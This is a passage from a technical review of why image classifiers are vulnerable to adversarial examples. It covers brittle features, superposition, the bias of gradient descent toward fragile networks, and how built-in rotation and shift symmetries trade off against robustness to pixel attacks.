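*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. The paper reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that a path in the direction of the attack crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. But the number of borders doesn't show how much the slope changes at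 each one. An attack can cross many borders and still succeed if the slope stays roughly the same.

A more serious gap is that near-linearity explains how a small change can flip the answer, but not why training produces a network on which this works. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can keep its score constant around each training image and still give different images different answers.

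### Fragile before any training

A network starts training with random weights, and mathematicians have proved that many networks in this state already have adversarial examples. The linear case shows why. A random list of weights w is nearly perpendicular to any given image x, so the score is typically small, about ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ / √d, where the double bars denote length. A change of length r in the direction of w moves the score by ‖w‖ · r. A change of length

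r ≈ ‖x‖ / √d

is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the score. For the photograph above, that is about 0.26% of the length of the image.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that nearly the same distance is enough for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough when there are two layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other types of unit. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. Its proof also bears on the dispute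 about linearity, because it shows that although the slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly, the total change over a short distance in these random networks is small compared with the slope itself.

All of these networks are fully connected. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the equivalent for random convolutional networks, again with a single gradient step. A simplified version of their argument needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

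- the network's output at x is no larger than some constant a
- the slope at x is at least some constant C
- within a distance of 2a/C from x, the slope changes by no more than C/3

The slope is then at least 2C/3 everywhere in that neighbourhood. Moving downhill by 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. The length of the image grows with its size, but the constants do not.

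These networks have not been trained, so flaws in training data cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham's theorem also holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

These results are weaker evidence about networks in use. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so reversing one is not an error in the usual sense, and training might remove the weakness. Depth also matters, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a sufficiently deep random network gives almost the same output for every input, so changing the input does not flip its answer. Daniely and Mehalel's proof requires smooth units, which excludes the standard ReLU. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with every image scaled to a length of 28, which makes the theoretical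 distance ‖x‖/√d equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found adversarial examples at a few times that distance, so training had not removed the weakness in these networks.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

In the linear explanation, the direction of an attack is a by-product of the weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the direction is meaningful, because attacks alter genuine patterns in the images that predict the label but that people do not notice.

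They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let δ be a change within the attacker's budget. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst possible change:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here E is the average over all images. A brittle feature is useful but not robust. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels equals 0.02 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel barely helps predict the label, but the noise in the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, a small fraction of the noise, reduces the accuracy to 2.3%.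 Standard training does not penalize a network for using such a feature, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts.

To test whether networks use brittle features in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features were informative:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. For each training image, they chose one of the ten categories at random and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that category.
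3. They gave the altered image the chosen category as its label, so a picture that people would still call a dog might have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, even though the photographs it was trained on look randomly labeled to a person. Random labels should teach a network nothing, leaving it at the 10% expected from guessing. Training on the original set gives 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, training on the altered set gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for the original.

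In a stricter version, the new label depended on the true category, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible features now consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that learned them would misclassify ordinary dogs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the restricted ImageNet. The faint changes that fool one network must therefore contain information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

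On this account, an attack on one network also often fools another because both have learned the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the stricter altered set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

A companion experiment removed brittle features from the training data. The researchers took a network that had already gone through adversarial training and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last hidden layer. The new pictures contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network given standard training on them had good accuracy on clean images and substantial accuracy under attack. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network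 instead, accuracy under attack was close to zero. The experiment supports their conclusion that vulnerability is partly a property of the data set, but the robust data came from a network that had trained on attacks, so it already contained information about which features are robust.

### Objections to brittle features

An attack could also change visible features slightly, and the new network might learn from those changes. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh tested this and found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. Leakage cannot explain the result in the stricter version, where learning the visible features lowers accuracy.

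Preetum Nakkiran raised a different problem by constructing adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which no network learns anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. They claim that brittle features are enough to cause adversarial examples, and a network without those features could still have bugs.

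Other work disputes what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if brittle features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle features are familiar to human vision. They may respond to small, highly predictive parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily imitate.

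If Ilyas and colleagues are right, networks lack the human knowledge of which patterns ought to count. They conclude that engineers will have to encode human priors explicitly in training to make networks robust. This supports the view that networks are missing knowledge, but that knowledge is more about how people judge similarity than about trucks or birds. The network has made no mistake by the standard of predicting labels on ordinary photographs.

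### Features that share directions

A later account locates the weakness in how a network stores its features. Suppose a layer has m units, so that its activity is a point in m dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only m directions can be mutually perpendicular. If the network needs more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The network's reading of feature j is then

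reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all other features. In ordinary images few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of j by 0.5, with no evidence for j in the image. This is the arithmetic of many small pushes again, with features in place of pixels.

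*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests the account on an artificial task where the right answer can always be computed. Each input contains several groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers calculated the best attack from the directions in that layer and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one.

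The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the input features were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their directions differently, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and the rate rose to 98%.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how attacks changed the scores of uninvolved categories, such as "horse" when a truck is misclassified as a car, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 categories, but only 0.16 when it had 10, so the overlaps explained little about the attacks in the wider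 layer. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose to 0.79 when a strong penalty on large weights pushed their activity into a few dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, the storing of more features than a network has units, may be the main cause. In small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition indirectly, using a second network trained to describe each layer's activity with a few features at a time. The descriptions were more accurate for robust versions of the ResNet-18,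 as we would expect if superposition causes vulnerability. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network of this kind, so the experiment cannot show how much of the vulnerability it causes.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They argue that a new network can learn from the altered images because these contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, which would explain the result without a separate class of brittle patterns. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. If so, a network could learn every relevant feature of trucks and still mistake a truck for an ostrich, because the weakness comes from storing many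 features in little space.

### Gradient descent prefers the fragile network

This doesn't explain why training would produce a fragile network when a robust one fits the same data. In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identified a setting where both exist and gradient descent finds the fragile one (*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*).

Their simplest example has d training inputs. Each has a single non-zero entry, of size √d, in a different position, and half the inputs belong to each class. Two networks classify them all correctly with the same scores. Each has one hidden unit per training input, and the units differ only in their weights and thresholds:

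sturdy: ReLU( 2 xⱼ · x / d − 1 )

fragile: ReLU( xⱼ · x / d )

xⱼ is the training input that belongs to unit j. In the sturdy network, the "−1" acts as a threshold. Each training input activates its own unit and stays well below the threshold of all the others, so no change shorter than √d/2 can flip the answer. In the fragile network, each input is exactly at the threshold of every other unit, so an attacker can activate all the units of the opposite class at once, and a change of length 2√2 flips the answer. With d = 10,000, the sturdy network withstands any change shorter than 50, while a change of length 2.83 flips the fragile network's answer.

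Gradient descent favours the fragile network because its weights are smaller. Earlier work established that, for common losses and this type of network, training that classifies every example correctly tends towards a solution of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where θ contains all the parameters. Strictly, it tends towards a point that satisfies the conditions for a minimum, which need not be the true minimum. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also give the largest distance to the boundary, so the preference is helpful. Vardi and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden layer the two goals can conflict. When the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and about as numerous as the dimensions, every solution of this kind is fragile, however many hidden units the network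 has. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, flips the answer for every training example.

Their main theorem covers only small data sets, and only the training examples, not new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that fall into clusters. Gradient descent then finds a network that classifies new examples almost perfectly, even if it has far more parameters than there are training examples, but a small perturbation can still fool it. The bias of gradient descent that prevents overfitting also produces these adversarial examples. The perturbation depends only on the clusters, so it also works on other inputs and on other networks trained on the same kind of data.

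### What happens when a network averages its clusters

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what the fragile network looks like. Their data consist of k clusters with centres μ₁, …, μₖ, all perpendicular to one another and of length √d. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class, and each example is a centre plus random noise. One can think of several breeds of dog under the single label "dog". They prove that gradient descent makes every hidden unit for a class respond about equally to all the centres in that class. Up to a constant factor, the trained network then computes

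f(x) = ReLU( P · x ) − ReLU( N · x )

where P is the sum of the positive centres and N is the sum of the negative ones.

The distance to the boundary follows in a few steps, if the classes have k/2 clusters each. At a positive centre μᵢ, the product P · μᵢ equals d, because μᵢ has squared length d and is perpendicular to the other centres. The product N · μᵢ is 0, so f = d. Now let the attacker subtract s · (P − N) from the input. This lowers the first product by s·k·d/2 and raises the second by the same amount, so f falls to d − s·k·d and reaches zero at s = 1/k. The vector P − N is a combination of k perpendicular centres and has length √(k·d). The change therefore has length

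(1/k) · √(k·d) = √(d/k)

A network with a separate unit and threshold for each cluster, like Vardi and colleagues' robust network, gives the same answer when an input at a cluster's centre is moved by any distance less than √d/2.

With d = 10,000 and k = 100, each centre has length 100. A change of length √(10,000/100) = 10 can fool the averaging network, while the network with separate units withstands changes of length up to at least 50. No classifier could do much better, since opposing centres are about 141 apart and their midpoint is about 71 from each. The averaging network correctly classifies ordinary examples, which contain random noise of length about 100. A change one tenth as long can fool it because that change shifts the input relative to all 100 clusters at once.

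The theorem does not cover these numbers. It requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, along with tiny starting weights and a fixed output layer. The calculation compares the two networks but does not prove that gradient descent would find the averaging one in this case. In a simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which also falls far short of the theorem's requirement on dimensions, Li and colleagues found that the trained weights lined up about equally with every centre in their class.

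### Labels for the individual clusters

A network can learn two-class labels without distinguishing the clusters within each class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a similar network to predict each example's cluster, then turned it into a two-class classifier by adding its probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones. They prove that gradient descent now aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. To cause an error, an attacker must make the input match some cluster of the wrong class about as well as it matches its true cluster, and small changes towards many clusters no longer add up to an error.

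The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Each of its outputs responds to the centre of its own cluster and, more weakly, to the centres of all the other clusters in the same class. Gradient descent does not produce this network, so robustness here depends on both the labels and the learning procedure.

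To check the idea on images, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The two-class task was to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and the first five categories from the last five in CIFAR-10. One network learned only the two-class labels. Another learned all ten categories, and the researchers combined its scores into a two-class answer. Neither network had trained on attacks, but the one trained on ten categories had higher robust accuracy on both data sets as the L2 budget of a PGD attack grew. This may overstate the real advantage, because the researchers used only PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

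Of the three mechanisms, this one most clearly supports the claim that missing knowledge makes networks fragile. The cluster labels contain no information about attacks, yet in the theorem, training on them increases the smallest change that can flip the answer by a factor of order √k, for all but a vanishing share of inputs. The missing knowledge mattered because gradient descent, given only the two-class labels, found a fragile network even though a robust one also fit them.

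The proof holds only for two-layer networks and for round, perpendicular clusters that can be identified in advance. Photographs of dogs are not already sorted into such clusters, and labelling the parts of each object is only roughly equivalent to sorting them this way.

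## Building in symmetry: protection against some changes, exposure to others

Nobody can list all the clusters that make up the category "dog", but designers know some simple facts about photographs. For example, a dog is still a dog when the camera moves slightly left or tilts by ten degrees. Such facts are symmetries, and designers can build some of them into a network's architecture. They can then attack the network with changes that the built-in symmetries cover and with changes that they don't.

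### From shifts to rotations and sizes

Let G be a collection of transformations, such as all shifts or all quarter turns, and let g·x be the image x after transformation g. A network or layer f is equivariant to G if

f(g·x) = ρ(g) · f(x) for every g in G and every image x

where ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. If ρ(g) leaves the output as it was, f is invariant. A network that traces a dog's outline should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the dog. A network that names the animal should be invariant.

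Convolution is already equivariant to shifts. If the network then averages each filter's responses over all positions (global average pooling), the result no longer depends on where the pattern was. Practical networks only approximate this, partly because many layers skip positions to save computation. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that the architecture then guarantees invariance only for shifts by multiples of the product of the layers' step sizes. With five layers that each move two positions at a time, those are multiples of 32 pixels, and the guarantee holds only for images whose edges wrap around.

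Group convolution, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, extends weight sharing to other transformations. For quarter turns, the first layer applies each filter w at every position t and in each of four orientations r:

output(t, r) = Σₚ x(p) · w( r⁻¹(p − t) )

The sum runs over the pixels p, and r⁻¹ turns the filter. One edge detector therefore produces four maps, one for each direction, so the network doesn't need to learn a separate detector for each. If the image makes a quarter turn, each map does too, and the four maps swap places in a fixed order.

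*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale-equivariant layer, designed to handle changes in size. The layer resizes the image by several factors, applies the same filters to each copy, then returns the results to a common size and combines them.

### Attacks that rotate and shift

An attacker can rotate or shift an image instead of adding noise to it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker choose an angle θ of up to 30° and shifts δu and δv of up to about 10% of the image size. The pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

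u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so they can try a grid of 775 combinations. An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 92.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 60.9% after one random combination and 2.8% under the worst combination in the grid. On ImageNet, the grid search reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 31.4%.

Gradient-based attacks, which are very effective on pixels, work badly here. On CIFAR-10, such an attack left accuracy at 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets stuck on a low peak.

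Shifts alone reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 66.2%, even though convolution is supposed to handle them. Without random cropping during training, accuracy under shifts was only 46.1%, so much of the network's tolerance came from augmentation. Shifts also push part of the picture out of the frame. When the researchers surrounded all images with a black border to prevent this, accuracy under shifts was 83.4%, compared with 91.8% for unshifted images.

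Adversarial training on pixel changes did little to help. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy against the grid. On handwritten digits, this training lowered accuracy from 26.0% with standard training to 1.2%.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether group convolutions help against such attacks, using rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to three pixels. They compared an ordinary 44-layer ResNet with a version that had the same number of parameters but was equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. On CIFAR-10, 77.9% of rotations fooled the ordinary network and 52.1% fooled the equivariant one. For shifts, the figures were 88.8% and 66.5%.

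The size of this gain is doubtful because Dumont and colleagues' ordinary network was strangely weak. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet correctly classified 88.5% of images after random shifts of up to three pixels, and 82.0% when trained without random cropping. Dumont and colleagues also report that, under attack, their ordinary network did well only on birds. A network that labelled nearly every altered image "bird" would also do well on birds and fail on the other nine categories.

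The other results were mixed. On ImageNet, a different rotation-equivariant design reduced the success rate of rotation attacks from 6.5% to 5.4% but raised the success rate of shift attacks from 3.4% to 4.3%. On handwritten digits, a network designed to be equivariant to rotations by any angle was more vulnerable to rotation attacks than an ordinary network (4.8% compared with 1.2%).

### In the architecture or in the training

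Data augmentation can also teach a network a symmetry. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared the two approaches for rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · D( f(x′), f(x) )

Here x′ is a transformed copy of the image x, D measures how much the network's output differs between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly encourages the network to give the same answer for x and x′, while random rotations alone do so only indirectly.

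An equivariant ResNet trained without rotations was only 16.9% accurate in the worst case. Its architecture covers quarter turns but not a tilt of 20°, so it needed training examples of the angles in between. With random rotations in training, it reached 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary ResNet. But an ordinary ResNet trained with random rotations and the penalty reached 73.5%, and one whose training also searched for damaging transformations reached 78.9%. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images, where the best of these networks scored 90.0% and the equivariant one 93.1%.

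*Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result for rotations by any angle. The method computes the average direction in which an image gets brighter, then rotates the image until that direction points upwards. A standard network then classifies the aligned image. All rotated copies of a picture should look the same after alignment, so the network doesn't have to learn that they show the same thing.

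| Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Rotations up to 30°, shifts up to 3 pixels | All rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Random transformations in training | 58.3% | 44.7% |
| Training on damaging transformations, with a penalty | 78.9% | 52.3% |
| Built-in symmetry plus random transformations | 71.6% | 71.1% |

Each column comes from a different experiment with a different network, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. These comparisons suggest that training is enough when the range of transformations is small, while built-in symmetry is more useful when rotations cover the full circle. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.0% to 88.0% with alignment alone and to 85.5% with random rotations alone. Photographs have a usual way up, and a network that ignores orientation cannot use this clue. On images of skin lesions, which have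 no natural orientation, the two methods together hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images (93.8% and 93.4%) and raised worst-case accuracy from 82.5% to 88.6%.

Alignment would guarantee invariance if images were continuous, but rotating a grid of pixels means estimating new pixel values. With alignment but no random rotations in training, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 34.6% when each new pixel copied its nearest neighbour and 74.5% with a smoother method (bicubic interpolation). The guarantee does hold for objects described as lists of points in three dimensions, which a computer can rotate without estimating values. When Gandikota and colleagues aligned each object by the directions in which its points spread out most, average and worst-case accuracy were both 78.5%. Training with random rotations alone gave 72.9% on average and 28.9% in the worst case.

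### Pixel attacks on symmetric networks

Pixel noise is a harder test of whether missing knowledge causes adversarial failures, because the built-in symmetries don't cover noise. Wang and colleagues report a gain even here. They trained a ten-layer network without adversarial training, making every convolution equivariant to quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 65.0% under PGD. An ordinary network with adversarial training kept 67.0% under PGD. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy under PGD was 37.8% for the equivariant network and 42.1% for the ordinary one.

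On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, they changed only the beginning of the network, adding rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches beside the ordinary convolution. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 29.6% with both branches, 24.7% with rotation alone, 21.3% with scale alone and 2.5% with neither. Most of the gain disappeared when they placed the layers one after another instead of side by side.

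They attacked the networks only with FGSM and PGD, not with AutoAttack, black-box attacks or an adaptive attack, so the experiment can't rule out that the new layers merely hide the gradient. There are two reasons to suspect that they do. First, the fully equivariant network kept 52.4% under PGD with a budget of 0.03, more than the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack with a slightly larger budget. One would expect a network that had never trained on attacks to do far worse. Second, Dumont and colleagues found no significant protection when they attacked their own equivariant networks with FGSM and with DeepFool, which searches for a very small successful change. Both attacks fooled the networks in almost all cases.

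Results on corrupted images are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues attacked networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with blur, fog, noise and similar damage. With an attack budget of 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy, the one with a rotation branch 13.6%, and the one with both branches 3.0%.

Their theory does not predict protection from noise either. They prove that an equivariant network is equally sensitive at an image and at its rotated copies, but this does not limit how sensitive it is. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, make the point in terms of attacks. Let T be a quarter turn and suppose that f is invariant to it. If adding δ to x fools the network, then adding the rotated noise Tδ to the rotated image Tx also fools it, because

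f(Tx + Tδ) = f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ)

Rotating an adversarial example does not change the size of its noise. If a network has perfect rotational symmetry, the rotated example therefore fools it too, and the symmetry does not make adversarial examples any harder to find.

### One white dot against one black dot

Symmetry can also make a network easier to fool. Singla and colleagues show this with two training images of d pixels each, one with a white dot on grey and the other with a black dot in the same place. If grey is 0, white 1 and black −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. A classifier that looks only at the dot's pixel has its boundary halfway between them, at distance 1 from each. To fool it, an attacker has to erase the dot, which leaves a plain grey picture that belongs to neither class.

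Now suppose that the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is. Take a linear score w·x whose weights have total length 1. When the white dot moves across the image, the score runs through all the weights in turn: w₁, then w₂, and so on up to w_d. They must all be positive, and the smallest one is the distance to the boundary for the worst-placed dot. That smallest weight is as large as possible when all the weights are equal, and then each is

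1/√d

The classifier now adds up all the pixels, so it measures only average brightness. Singla and colleagues prove that, for images in general, a linear classifier can use only average brightness if it has to put every shifted copy of an image in the same class.

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the distance 1/√d is about 0.036. If an attacker darkens every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, or about 0.0013, the white dot is still plainly visible, but the average brightness falls below zero and the classifier labels the image "black". For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the distance shrinks to about 0.0045.

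Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide convolutional network with two layers and global average pooling has the same boundary, even though neural networks are not linear. When they trained real networks on the two images, an attacker had to move an image a distance of nearly 1 to fool the fully connected network and about 1/√d to fool the convolutional one.

A shift-invariant classifier can avoid this weakness. For example, the rule "add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels, and answer white if the sum is positive" also ignores the dot's position, but an attacker would have to dim the dot to 0.5 and darken some other pixel to −0.5, a change of length 0.71. Training instead produced a rule based on average brightness, much as it produced the fragile network in Vardi and colleagues' example. The weakness comes from combining the symmetry with a learning procedure that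 favours a fragile rule.

### Shift invariance in real networks

To test the effect on real images, Singla and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. They varied only the padding, the border that lets a filter slide past the image's edge. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With full padding, the network is shift-invariant. The share of images that were classified the same way after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD attacks fell as the networks became more invariant.

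Comparisons between standard architectures also link shift invariance to lower adversarial robustness. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks. On ImageNet, two vision transformers gave shifted copies of an image the same label 84% and 78% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for two ResNets. The transformers were more robust. These architectures differ in many other ways, so the padding experiment is better evidence. All of these tests used PGD with few steps, and a stronger attack might narrow the gaps.

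Singla and colleagues also found a case where shift invariance helps. They trained networks on artificial signals made of waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. With 50 signals per class, the convolutional network was harder to fool. Its average distance to an adversarial example was 0.27, compared with 0.13 for the fully connected network. With random, mutually perpendicular signals, the convolutional network was easier to fool, at 0.03 compared with 0.11.

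Shifting a wave produces a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so it adds no new directions to the data. But shifted copies of a random signal point in many new directions, and the network has to fit its boundary between all of them. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance does harm when the extra copies bring the classes closer together.

### Rotations against pixel noise

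Kamath and colleagues found a similar conflict between rotations and pixel attacks. In their mathematical model, one input value equals the label with probability p, and many others each carry a faint trace of it. Rotation rearranges the faint values and leaves the first one alone. A classifier can be accurate on rotated inputs only by combining the faint values, which an attacker can reverse with small changes, like the brittle features of Ilyas and colleagues. If accuracy on rotated inputs is A, accuracy under attack is at most

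1 − A(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.7 and A = 97%, for example, the limit is 58%.

In experiments on several image collections, ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks trained on wider ranges of rotation gave answers that were more stable under rotation but less stable under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets had the reverse effect.

Combining the two kinds of training produced a compromise. The table shows results for an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and rotations by any angle.

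| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on randomly rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, with random rotations | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Random rotations first, then both with gradually rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 44.9% to 32.8%, but it also lowered clean accuracy. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack, which was 56% for adversarial training alone and 60% with rotations added. The network had trouble learning everything at once, but the images it could still classify were no easier to attack. The networks without adversarial training give better evidence that rotation invariance and robustness conflict,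 because their average distance to the decision boundary shrank as the range of rotations grew.

### When a network ignores too much

A built-in symmetry must also hold for the task. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so a digit classifier that ignores all rotations cannot tell them apart. The same problem can arise with pixel noise. Robustness within a budget ε is also a kind of invariance, because it requires the network to ignore every change smaller than ε, including any that turns one digit into another.

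Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this failure in 2018. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one, as an image altered within the allowed limit that people label differently from the original while the network's answer stays the same.

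They made such examples from handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each of 100 digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, found the closest match and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

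The researchers then tested a network mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the standard test set under any change within this budget. The network agreed with people on about 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatic examples, including many where people now saw a different digit. The proof was correct, but it was wrong to assume that no change within the budget alters the right answer.

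Other robust networks failed in the same way. On the automatically generated examples that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, and one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacks agreed 16% of the time. That network had trained with a smaller budget of 0.3, so these examples lie outside the range it was meant to resist. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with different budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

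True symmetries can partly correct this excess. Adding small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often. A slightly moved 3 can have pixel values close to those of a 5, which makes it harder for a network to ignore large changes and still classify the training digits correctly. Networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

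To solve the problem, a distance measure that replaced L-infinity or L2 would have to place any two images that people label alike closer together than any two that they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had it could label each new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

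## Building in knowledge of parts and rules

Symmetries describe how an image can change while its label stays the same. Designers also know facts about the labeled objects, such as that a bird has a head joined to a torso and a stop sign has eight sides. A classifier built with this knowledge could check whether its answer fits the rest of the image, so an attacker would have to change several features consistently to fool it. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that finer labels can make a simple network more robust, and they regard experiments with part labels as consistent with their theorem.

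### Recognising a bird by its parts

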